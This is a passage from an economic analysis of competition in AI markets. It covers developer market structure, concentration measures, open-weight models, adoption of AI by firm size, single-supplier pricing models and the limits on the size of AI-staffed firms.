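| 4 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

When the fixed cost is 16, a fifth firm stays out because its entry would reduce each firm's earnings before that cost to about 11. The monopolist in the last row makes no profit after paying its fixed cost, and neither do the firms in the nine-firm market. A regulator therefore couldn't distinguish the two markets by profits alone, although the monopolist's customers pay five times as much above marginal cost.

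Growth in demand can make room for more firms. If the market grows from 400 to 1,600 and the fixed cost stays at 16, the number of firms rises from four to nine. Demand for AI is growing extremely fast, but that alone may not be enough to make room for more firms.

However, the economist John Sutton pointed out in the early 1990s that some fixed costs grow with the market. When firms can improve quality through fixed spending, such as research or advertising, a bigger market makes a better product worth more, so rivals spend more to outdo one another. If the fixed cost in the example rises from 16 to 64 as the market quadruples, there is still room for only four firms, and a rise to 400 leaves room for only one.

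Frontier models fit Sutton's argument well, since the scaling laws let developers improve quality by spending more on compute. But a firm that spends more on quality drives out its rivals only if buyers want the best product enough to pay for it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. On an index of model ability, the best available model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, yet 90% of the text that customers processed went through models scoring about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. The pressure to keep spending on quality is probably strongest in programming and much weaker for simple tasks.

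Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its spending on compute and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while that spending over the first nine months was a little over four times as high. But Anthropic may have taken customers from other developers, so its growth doesn't show that the market has room for more of them. The $895 billion of commitments also suggests that costs will catch up.

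### Why identical models cannot pay for their training

In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to produce. Competition is harsher if they choose prices instead, as in Joseph Bertrand's model. Suppose two developers each spend $4 billion on training and end up with identical models. Running either model costs $1 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). If one developer charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take every customer. The first then cuts its own price, and this continues until both charge $1, which covers the cost of running the models but none of the $4 billion each developer spent on training.

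A second developer that foresees this price war will not enter, so the first has the market to itself and can charge well above $1. Fierce price competition can therefore leave a market with fewer firms than mild competition would.

In November 2024 the market looked a lot like Bertrand's model. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, OpenAI's best model was only 37 points ahead of Google's, which means users would prefer the OpenAI model's answer about 55% of the time. According to Korinek and Vipra, many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

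Differences between products weaken this competition. Suppose the most loyal customers of each model would pay up to $2 more per million tokens for their favourite, and other customers' preferences are spread evenly between these extremes. Neither developer can now win the whole market with a slightly lower price. In the standard model of this situation, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1929, both charge $2 above marginal cost, or $3. If customers buy 4 billion units in total, each developer sells 2 billion and has $4 billion left after marginal costs, just enough to cover training.

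Demirer and colleagues found signs of such differences, with no model leading in every kind of work. Google had the most-used model in just over half of the categories of work they studied, while programmers favoured Anthropic's models until xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a cheap coding model in August 2025. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of the customers who used it came from older versions.

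Anthropic's accounts suggest that it can now charge well above its running costs. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on compute and infrastructure. That spending includes training, so its prices averaged at least 1.72 times the computing cost of serving its customers. The description of prices in 2024 no longer fits at least one leading developer, and the higher markup helps it keep paying for new models.

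Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. More than 20 companies may host the same model, and they didn't have to pay for its training. Their prices still differ a lot, and faster services tend to charge more, so they don't compete quite as Bertrand's model predicts. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cut its price by 10% gained only slightly more than 10% in usage, at least in the short run. But a developer that gives its model away can't rely on these hosts to repay its training costs, so it needs another source of income.

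### Entry, exit and falling prices

At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI. Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, received another 30%, and Google received 7%. Within a year, OpenAI's technical lead had almost disappeared, although it still had by far the most users. xAI reached the top three on a leaderboard of AI models 17 months after Elon Musk founded it. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders.

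Some developers left the market just as quickly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of keeping up was an important reason for these exits.

During 2025 the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers more than tripled. Nearly all of the new developers released open-weight models. The number of developers with closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, stayed at ten from April onwards. Fixed costs seem to have limited entry among closed developers.

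The lead has changed often among firms already in the market. Anthropic had half of OpenRouter's usage early in 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then took a large share from both. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed in February. But those ten accounted for about 60% of usage, so the market was still concentrated in a few models at any one time.

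Prices for a given level of ability have fallen sharply. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models as these came out. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for its predecessor, and developers of closed models rarely changed a model's price after release. They competed mainly by offering a better model at the old price, which takes the kind of spending on quality that Sutton described.

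Frontier developers have to pay the fixed cost of training repeatedly, because a developer that stopped training new models would soon have little to sell at frontier prices. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models had become less attractive relative to OpenAI's.

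Price pressure on the leaders has been milder. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

Customers can switch, but most settle on one model. Demirer and colleagues also studied business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these customers still sent over 90% of their work to one model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work. Azure offered few closed models apart from OpenAI's in that period, so many of them may have been comparing one OpenAI model with another.

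The consultancy RBB Economics wrote *Generative AI* (2026) for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. The paper cites falling prices, frequent changes of leader and the success of start-ups that build applications, and concludes that authorities should stay watchful and avoid broad regulation in advance.

The changes of leader are good evidence for this view, and also appear in Demirer and colleagues' data. (Two of those four economists work at Microsoft and one has a position at Amazon, so that study isn't entirely independent of the industry either.) Falling prices are weaker evidence, because even a monopolist lowers its price when its costs fall. With linear demand, it passes on half the saving. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen so far that prices would have dropped under almost any market structure.

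### Market shares depend on what one counts

Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,149 for frontier models from each provider's share of usage on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. The largest provider had 19%, and every other provider had less than 16%. A market of about 8.7 equal-sized firms would have the same HHI, which is well below the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for a highly concentrated market. The figure is a lower bound because he left out the small providers that OpenRouter groups together, but their squared shares would probably add little.

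The larger problem is that OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and about half of its recent usage in Demirer and colleagues' data was programming. People who sign up for a service that offers hundreds of models are probably also more willing than most to switch between them. Large companies can buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, and people who use the ChatGPT app don't appear in the data. OpenRouter processed just over 100 trillion tokens in nearly all of 2025, while Azure's equivalent service processed 100 trillion in the second quarter alone. Akimitsu calls his usage figures a snapshot of one platform.

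Other measures also have problems. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds it difficult to get comparable data that cover the whole market. Revenue leaves out companies that run a free model on their own machines. Token counts give a cheap translation and an expensive piece of programming equal weight if they are the same length. One download may serve a million people or nobody, and closed models can't be downloaded. Web traffic includes people who visit a chatbot's site but not businesses that connect their software directly to a model.

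These choices can change whether the market looks concentrated. It looks fragmented when measured by tokens on OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026. According to *Open Weights vs Closed Weights*, a blog post by the AI software company MindStudio, open-weight models overtook closed ones in summer 2026 on Vercel, a platform that hosts websites and applications. The post reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek passed Anthropic there, with 25.2% of tokens against 24.5%, but that Anthropic and OpenAI still received the overwhelming majority of spending.

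Another software company, Datasaur, cites usage figures in which Anthropic had 30% of the volume but 65.1% of the spending. Anthropic's customers were therefore paying more than four times as much per unit as other providers' customers. Anthropic's share alone would add 900 points to an HHI calculated from volume, but 4,238 to one calculated from spending, which is more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Vendors' blogs are poor sources for exact shares, but the gap between volume and spending is large enough to matter even if the figures are somewhat wrong.

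Other evidence also suggests that revenue is concentrated. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July. Spending shares from the end of 2023 give an HHI of at least 4,810 if Microsoft's sales are counted with OpenAI's. Nobody can calculate a reliable HHI for 2026 without comparable revenue figures for all the main developers, but it seems very likely to be well above 1,149.

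A leading AI developer could keep consumers for longer than it keeps business customers. A software company can test several models on its own tasks and switch to the best one, but a consumer who is used to one chatbot may not bother to compare it with others. In late 2024, OpenAI had a significant lead in users, although its models were barely ahead in quality.

At the other extreme, Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 490 for 2025, based on Epoch AI's count of which organisations produced frontier models. The count gives a model with few users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions, so the HHI is some indication of how many organisations can build such models but very little indication of who has market power.

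Thomas argues that where nobody can calculate proper shares, the usual steps of defining a market, measuring shares and judging market power merge into a single analysis of competition. This makes the legal thresholds hard to use. On Datasaur's figures, Anthropic's share would be well below the European Commission's usual 40% floor for dominance if measured by volume, and well above it if measured by spending. Revenue is usually the better guide to market power, because a firm that keeps its customers while charging several times as much as its rivals probably has something they can't easily match. But that power won't last long if the higher price reflects a better model that competitors will equal in six months.

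### How followers catch up

A follower can spend less than the leader did because it already knows what works. It can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model a large number of questions and training its own model, usually a smaller one, to give similar answers. This saves some of the cost of creating training data and discovering good methods. Demirer and colleagues found distilled models in commercial use.

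The Cournot example shows why this can hurt the developer that paid for the original. In a market of size 400, a single firm with a fixed cost of 100 just breaks even. If a follower can build an equivalent product for 16, it will enter, and each firm will earn about 44 before fixed costs. Customers benefit from the lower price, but the leader loses 56. If the leader had expected this, it would not have spent the 100, and there would have been nothing to copy. Developers of closed models commonly forbid customers from using the models' answers to train competing ones, though this is hard to enforce.

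Copying takes time, which gives the leader a chance to recover its costs. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so it may collect much of a model's income before a free equivalent appears. A shorter lag would leave less time to recover training costs, and a longer one would give the leaders more power over prices.

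Open-weight models have improved enough to limit what closed developers can charge for older abilities. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models, after adjusting for measured ability and other features. A summary of a 2026 report by NeuronFeed gives a smaller gap, with open-weight models typically costing about two-thirds less than comparable closed models.

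Many customers have nevertheless been willing to pay more. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter usage rose to 45% in August 2025 but fell back to 25% by December. The index of ability may miss qualities that customers care about, or customers may worry about privacy, reliability and support. But Chinese open-weight models had a 66% share the following July, so this can change quickly, at least among OpenRouter's customers.

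The supply of open models depends heavily on Chinese companies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models using downloads, adapted versions and other measures. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in summer 2025 and then extended their lead. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, or Western governments restricted the use of their models, closed developers in the United States would face much less competition from open models.

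A company may be able to download a model but not afford to run it. K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, needs at least 64 specialised chips across eight machines. Few small companies would buy that many, but they can rent access from a company that has them. Open weights therefore spare new hosts the cost of training a model, but everyone still depends on the far more concentrated supply of chips.

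### When developers stop being open

Meta gave away its Llama models for several years. Korinek and Vipra offer two reasons. Meta earns its money from advertising, so free models didn't undercut its main business. Its first Llama model was also too weak to sell against those of the leading firms. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. In April 2026 Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights.

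*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of such decisions. In it, a developer chooses its price and how open to be. Another company, such as the maker of a coding tool, adapts the developer's AI model for its own customers and gets better at using it. When a rival developer arrives later, the company can stay or switch. Openness makes the first developer's AI model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching easier, because the company can reuse some of the published tools and methods with the rival's.

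The developer's best choice depends on how much the customer learns that is useful only with the first model. If the customer learns very little, keeping it would be too expensive, so the developer is fully open, charges a high price while it can and lets the customer leave. If the customer learns more, it becomes worth keeping, so the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer can be somewhat more open again. It charges a low price at first, so that the customer uses the model heavily and has more to lose by leaving.

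This plausibly explains why developers become less open as they acquire customers worth keeping, though it doesn't prove that Meta reasoned this way. Other developers mix the two approaches. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its best ones closed. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, gives away its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them on its cloud.

Xu and colleagues find that a law requiring full openness to protect competition can backfire. A developer that can no longer hope to keep its customers has no reason to offer them a low price at the start, so it charges more and they use the model less. In some cases this loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The problem can disappear if customers can take what they have learned to a rival's model. Common technical standards, which Korinek and Vipra suggest to make switching easier for business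 users, might therefore do more good than forcing developers to publish everything.

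## Businesses that use AI: whether large firms gain most

Even if competition between developers keeps AI cheap, the industries that buy it could become more concentrated. Large firms have more records to use with it and more sales over which to spread the cost of setting it up. On the other hand, a corner shop may gain more than a bank from a cheap substitute for lawyers, analysts and programmers, because the bank already employs them and the shop can't afford to.

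### Adoption by firm size

So far, large firms use AI much more than small ones. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, 20% of firms used AI in 2025, compared with over 52% of large firms, according to OECD data reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every European country it covered. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found that differences between sectors did not explain the gap in 15 OECD countries.

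In the United States, the Census Bureau found that about 18% of businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was about 32%, according to *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. If 18% of businesses employ 32% of workers, the average adopter has about twice as many workers as the average non-adopter.

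The gap is wider for some uses than for others. In *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, Nordqvist (2026) reports OECD figures for 2025 showing that 26.7% of large firms used AI for cybersecurity, compared with 9.6% of medium-sized firms and 3.7% of small ones. A small firm may not have anyone whose job is computer security, whether or not it uses AI.

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used it. Usage was higher at more productive firms and at younger ones, which tend to be smaller. But nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Large firms' lead in adoption had therefore probably not yet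 given most of them much advantage over their competitors.

### Fixed costs, data and rented expertise

The main expense of adopting AI is usually reorganising work, training staff and securing data. Suppose this costs $500,000 and AI then cuts a firm's annual running costs by 4%. A firm with running costs of $12.5 million a year recovers the money in one year, while a firm with running costs of $1.25 million needs ten. If the set-up cost falls to $50,000, the smaller firm can also recover it in a year. High set-up costs therefore favour large firms, but this advantage shrinks as AI becomes easier to install.

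Large firms also have more data of their own. This mattered a great deal for older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict which borrowers will default, because lenders typically trained them on their own records. A generative model, by contrast, is already trained on other people's data when a business rents it. Firooz and colleagues cite work by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, which found that cheaper computing, for example after the launch of Amazon's cloud service, favoured large firms with a lot of data and raised concentration. The same work found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helped smaller firms and reduced concentration by making raw data easier to process.

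A small business can also use a rented model in place of expertise it would otherwise have to hire. A start-up that needs a few hours of legal drafting and programming a week, for example, doesn't have to employ a lawyer and a programmer. A background note by the OECD (2025) suggests that AI may lower barriers to entry and reduce minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a firm can reach the lowest average cost.

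Some firms are already making this substitution. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracked what thousands of companies spent on online freelancers and AI providers from 2021 to 2025. Those that had relied most on freelancers were more likely to replace them with AI, and they added less than a dollar of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelancers.

Danish data show a similar pattern in hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that by late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind its earlier path than employment at non-adopters had. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. This fits the idea that small firms rent AI instead of recruiting, although it doesn't show that they sold more. It also makes employment a poor guide to concentration,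 because small firms' share of jobs could fall while their share of sales stayed the same.

The best evidence that AI can make small firms grow comes from a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software merchants use to run their shops. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied merchants with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), comparing those that used the AI with similar ones that didn't, before and after adoption. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders, and the smallest merchants had the largest proportional gains. Sales and the entry of new sellers also rose in the product categories where buyers had previously struggled most to find what they wanted, so adopters weren't simply taking customers from other merchants.

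However, the platform had paid to develop these merchants' tools and drew on data from all its sellers, so a merchant needed neither a large budget nor a long sales history. Most firms have to do more of this themselves. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of more than 12,000 European and US firms published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that adoption raised labour productivity in European firms by 4%, with the largest gains at medium and large firms. It also found that spending on software, data and training supported these gains. These findings are compatible with the merchants' results if small firms benefit most when someone else pays the fixed costs. But a merchant that relies on a platform's AI also depends on what the platform later charges for it.

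### Concentration and markups after adoption

Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) studied publicly traded US companies between 2010 and 2018, before generative AI was widely available. They found that large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew more as a result. Industries where the share of AI workers rose faster also became more concentrated. Firooz and colleagues cite a study of China by Lu, Phillips and Yang that also linked AI adoption with rising concentration.

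Firooz and colleagues repeated the US analysis using job advertisements for AI skills as a measure of firms' investment in AI. They compared changes across about 88 industries, controlling for broad sector and for each industry's initial sales, employment and wages. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where AI's share of job advertisements grew by one standard deviation more, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more and the HHI rose by about 30% more.

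The link between AI and concentration disappeared between 2019 and 2025, while adoption was speeding up. For those years, the same comparison gave 0.1 percentage points for the largest firm's share and less than 1% for the HHI. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and both are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

Job advertisements may have become a worse measure of adoption over this period. In 2015 a company that wanted to use AI usually had to hire specialists. By 2025 a small firm could subscribe to a chatbot without advertising for specialists, so the data would miss many of these firms. This could weaken the measured link even if the true link had not changed. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same advertisements were still associated with faster growth in markups after 2019.

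That link with markups is weak evidence that adopters gained power over their customers. Firooz and colleagues infer markups from the cost of goods sold, as De Loecker and colleagues do, so the measured markup rises when a firm merely shifts spending from production staff to overhead. Replacing staff with AI could easily cause that shift.

There is better reason to think that some uses of AI help large firms. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied software that uses AI to set prices. According to Firooz and colleagues' summary, large firms were more likely to adopt it, and adopters grew faster and had higher markups, particularly if they were large. But Gozen, Gunes and Karaca (2025), in *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics*, found that hiring AI specialists was associated with a smaller increase in sales at larger US firms, although large firms were much more likely to hire them.

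*Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), an OECD study published in July 2026, aims to separate several of these effects. It combines several sources of data on individual firms, including adoption, patents and start-ups, and distinguishes firms that use AI from firms that develop it, and generative AI from older kinds. It found no statistically significant association between adopting non-generative AI and increased market power, though there could be an increase too small for the study to detect. This finding is compatible with Babina and colleagues' results, because a firm can gain market share by lowering its costs without raising its markup.

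Calligaris and colleagues studied firms' exposure to generative AI and found opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. This evidence is descriptive, so it gives some indication of which firms could benefit but can't establish which have. A five-person firm with skilled staff and well-organised records might be better placed to benefit than a large company with neither.

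They found clearer signs of market power among developers. Firms that patented AI inventions had faster markup growth, especially in information and communications technology, where AI is a product that firms sell. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was. Part of the higher markup presumably pays for research. Successful firms may also file more patents, so these correlations don't prove that AI caused the increase. Still, they suggest that inventing AI has given firms more of an advantage than using it.

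### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues built a model that could explain why the link with concentration disappeared. In it, more productive firms are larger. A firm can pay a fixed cost to use AI, which takes over work from employees without AI skills. Firms adopt AI if it raises their profits, which it does only for those above a certain level of productivity.

Larger firms in the model also have higher markups, because their customers are less sensitive to price. If *q* is a firm's output relative to the average, then:

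price elasticity of demand = 7.21 × *q*^(−0.24)

markup = elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1)

A firm of average size has a markup of 1.16, and one ten times as large has a markup of 1.32.

When AI becomes cheaper, firms that already use it can lower their costs further and take business from the rest, which raises concentration. But the lower price also leads some smaller firms to adopt AI and win business back. For example, in an industry where the leader has 20% of sales and eight smaller firms have 10% each, the HHI is 1,200. If only the leader adopts AI and its share rises to 28%, the others fall to 9% each and the HHI rises to 1,432. If the other eight then adopt AI and the old shares return, the HHI falls back to 1,200.

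To estimate when the second effect takes over, Firooz and colleagues took most of the model's values from other research and chose the remaining five so that the model roughly matched five US figures. Those figures included the share of firms using AI, those firms' share of employment and the share of jobs that involve AI. They used the price of graphics chips to represent the price of AI.

In the resulting model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The Census Bureau's figure is already about 18%, so if the model is right, concentration should fall as adoption spreads. Concentration also rises and then falls when firms can improve the AI with their own data, even though that might seem likely to keep large firms ahead permanently.

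The general pattern is plausible, but I wouldn't put much weight on the 15%. The calibrated model has an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, and a different survey would have given a different target. In an adoption rate, a florist who drafts emails with AI also counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending department around it. If large firms keep using AI far more intensively than small ones, concentration could keep rising well after most small firms have adopted it.

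In the model, markups don't necessarily rise and fall with concentration. If adoption spreads because AI gets cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, since adopters keep part of the saving. If it spreads because the set-up cost falls, the average markup rises at first, then falls as small firms with low markups gain customers. Firooz and colleagues find that a subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue would maximise welfare. A larger subsidy would raise productivity further, but the harm from higher markups would outweigh the gain.

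### When one supplier sets the price of AI

The San Francisco model has many AI suppliers, and new ones can enter. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine what happens if a country has to buy AI from a single foreign company. In their main model, businesses in one sector can use AI to replace a group of workers they call unskilled. These workers move to the rest of the economy, where each additional worker adds less output than the last, so their wages fall.

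The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit a business produces with AI. It can also charge an access fee, which a business pays whatever its output. A usage fee raises marginal cost, and businesses add their normal markup on top. An access fee leaves marginal cost unchanged but adds to fixed cost, so fewer businesses can survive:

number of firms = *E* × (*μ* − 1) / [*μ* × (*F* + *φ*)]

Here *E* is customers' total spending, *μ* is the markup, *F* is each firm's other fixed cost and *φ* is the access fee. The products differ, so customers are worse off when a firm disappears, even if the remaining firms charge the same price.

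Businesses can go back to employing people if the fees for AI are too high. Athey and Scott Morton use the term "adoption frontier" for the highest combinations of access and usage fees that businesses will accept. Along this frontier, a higher access fee requires a lower usage fee. The frontier also depends on wages, because displaced workers' lower pay makes it cheaper to employ people instead of using AI.

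In this illustrative example, customers spend $1 billion a year, the markup is 1.25 and each firm has a fixed cost of $1 million. Without AI, making one unit takes $4 of skilled labour and $6 of unskilled labour. With AI, it takes $4 of skilled labour plus the usage fee. The displaced unskilled workers' wages fall by a sixth, so the old method now costs $9 a unit. For simplicity, total spending and wages are the same in every case with AI.

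| Case | Usage fee per unit | Access fee per firm | Price | Firms | Price adjusted for variety (no AI = 100) | Supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | – | $12.50 | 200 | 100 | – |
| Cheap AI | $1 | $0 | $6.25 | 200 | 50 | $160 million |
| Monopoly, no regulation | $3.57 | $1 million | $9.46 | 100 | 90 | $477 million |
| Usage fee capped | $2 | $4.06 million | $7.50 | 40 | 90 | $427 million |
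| Both fees capped | $2 | $1 million | $7.50 | 100 | 71 | $367 million |

The monopolist in the third row charges close to the most profitable combination of fees. Its access fee doubles each firm's fixed cost and halves the number of firms, which hurts customers as much as a 19% price rise would. Customers are still 10% better off than without AI, but only because the displaced workers now earn less. The monopolist can charge so much that AI is no better for businesses than the old method would be at the new, lower wages.

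If a regulator caps the usage fee at $2, AI becomes more attractive to businesses, so the supplier can raise the access fee from $1 million to $4.06 million before any of them would give up AI. The price customers pay drops to $7.50, but 60 of the 100 firms close, and customers are no better off overall. The higher access fee recovers just over half of the revenue the supplier would otherwise have lost to the cap. If the regulator bans the access fee instead, the supplier can raise the usage fee to $5, and customers are again no better off. They gain only when the regulator limits both fees.

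Displaced workers may suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Suppose households spend a fifth of their income on this sector's products and other prices don't change. With cheap AI, the displaced workers' wages fall by 17% and the cost of living falls by 13%, so their real wages fall by about 4%. If the monopolist charges its fees, the cost of living falls by only 2%, and their real wages are 15% lower than before AI.

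When a machine becomes more expensive, the workers it competes with usually benefit because some employers hire them back. In this model, a business either uses AI or doesn't, so a higher fee brings back no jobs as long as it stays within the frontier. But AI doesn't always harm displaced workers in the first place. If households spent half their income on the sector's products, cheap AI would raise these workers' real wages by 18% despite the pay cut. The result also depends on the jobs they move into. Unskilled workers can be partly protected if employers elsewhere need skilled and unskilled labour in fairly fixed proportions.

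The example leaves out another loss in the full model. Both fees go abroad, which reduces national income. Athey and Scott Morton think this may also roughly describe a country with domestic AI companies whose profits reach few people. They recommend controlling both fees and helping displaced workers find productive work, but acknowledge that limiting profits too much could discourage investment in better AI.

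Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for many technology companies, discussed the paper at a conference. Her *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025) appears in the same volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Her earlier article, *How does competition policy need to change in a world of artificial intelligence?* (2024), treats AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. It starts from that fall in costs, whereas Athey and Scott Morton are mainly concerned with who keeps the savings.

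The model assumes a single supplier, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying it today. The OECD's 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, counts eight developers offering the best available model at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier. It estimates that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments by 174 million US consumers to study demand for AI subscriptions. It found that consumers were very sensitive to price and saw the services as increasingly close substitutes. Business customers may be less willing to switch once they have built a model into their systems.

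Developers mostly charge businesses by the token rather than for access, so the harm that access fees do to market entry is still largely a future risk. But a contract with a high minimum payment would have a similar effect to an access fee, because a small firm would have to pay the minimum however little it used. According to the OECD brief, AI agents also use far more tokens per task than simpler tools, so the total cost of using AI may rise even as each token gets cheaper.

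## Firms staffed by AI: whether the limits on size disappear

The businesses in these studies still employ people to do most of the work and to manage it. The most extreme forecasts of concentration are about companies in which AI does both. Such a company could add a thousand engineers by copying one AI that does the job well, and it might keep growing well past the size at which a human organisation becomes too big to manage. Whether that is plausible depends on what stops firms from growing today.

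### Why firms stop growing

In a 1937 essay, the economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist when a carmaker, for example, could buy every part and every hour of work on the market. Using a market costs money, he argued, because someone has to find suppliers, negotiate and enforce contracts. A firm avoids much of this cost by employing people and telling them what to do. But a larger organisation is harder to run, so a firm stops growing when doing one more job itself would cost as much as buying it from outside.

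Firms become harder to run as they grow. A company that needs 1,000 engineers has to recruit well beyond the best candidates and then train everyone. Managers lose information as they pass it upwards. If each of five layers passes on 90% of what matters, only 59% reaches the top. Incentives also weaken, since a partner in a ten-person firm keeps about a tenth of the extra profit from working harder, while one of 10,000 employee-owners keeps a ten-thousandth.

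Supervision also limits firm size. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024) models a firm as many workers plus one "solver", who knows more than they do and helps them with problems they can't solve themselves. If the solver has time for 20 questions a day and each worker gets stuck twice a day, the firm can have ten workers. If the workers know more and get stuck only once a day, it can have 20. Economists use the term "span of control" for the number of people one manager can handle.

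Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and hard to write down. A shopkeeper's sense of what the neighbourhood will buy next week is one example. Hayek was criticising central planning of whole economies, but the head office of a very large firm also has difficulty gathering this kind of knowledge.

### What copying would change

Technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that people think too much about how clever each AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs have because they are digital. A company can copy AIs, distil them into smaller versions, merge them and run far more of them. Patel expects firms in which AIs are both the workers and the managers to grow, coordinate and improve faster than any firm has before.

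If Patel is right, most of the limits on size weaken together. The thousandth copy of a good engineer is as good as the first and needs no training. Copies of a manager can each supervise a small group and share complete records, so less information is lost between layers. Copies that pursue the company's goals don't need a share of the profit to work hard. But copying also creates a new weakness, because every copy has the original's faults.

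The change could come in stages. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history published on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Other companies then automate their management while keeping human boards and some human staff, and many replace people in physical jobs only when cheap robots arrive in the late 2030s. This order seems reasonable, though a story is not evidence for it. Automating in this order would remove the limit on management first.

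Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply to Hayek directly. In their model, a headquarters works with a local manager, say of a café. Each can make the café more profitable through investments that no contract can specify in advance, so they bargain over the profit afterwards. Each gets what they could have earned alone, plus half of the extra profit from working together. It follows that:

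gain from investing = ½ × increase in joint profit + ½ × increase in what the investor could earn alone

Suppose the manager could spend $30,000 worth of effort on learning local tastes, which would add $50,000 to joint profit. If she owns the premises, the same knowledge would add $40,000 to what she could earn alone, so she would gain $45,000 and make the effort. If headquarters owns the premises, she can't run a café alone, so she would gain only $25,000 and wouldn't make the effort. Headquarters could spend $60,000 on a forecasting system that would add $100,000 to joint profit. But even if it owns the premises, it can't run the café without the manager's knowledge, so it would gain only $50,000 and wouldn't invest. The manager should therefore own the premises.

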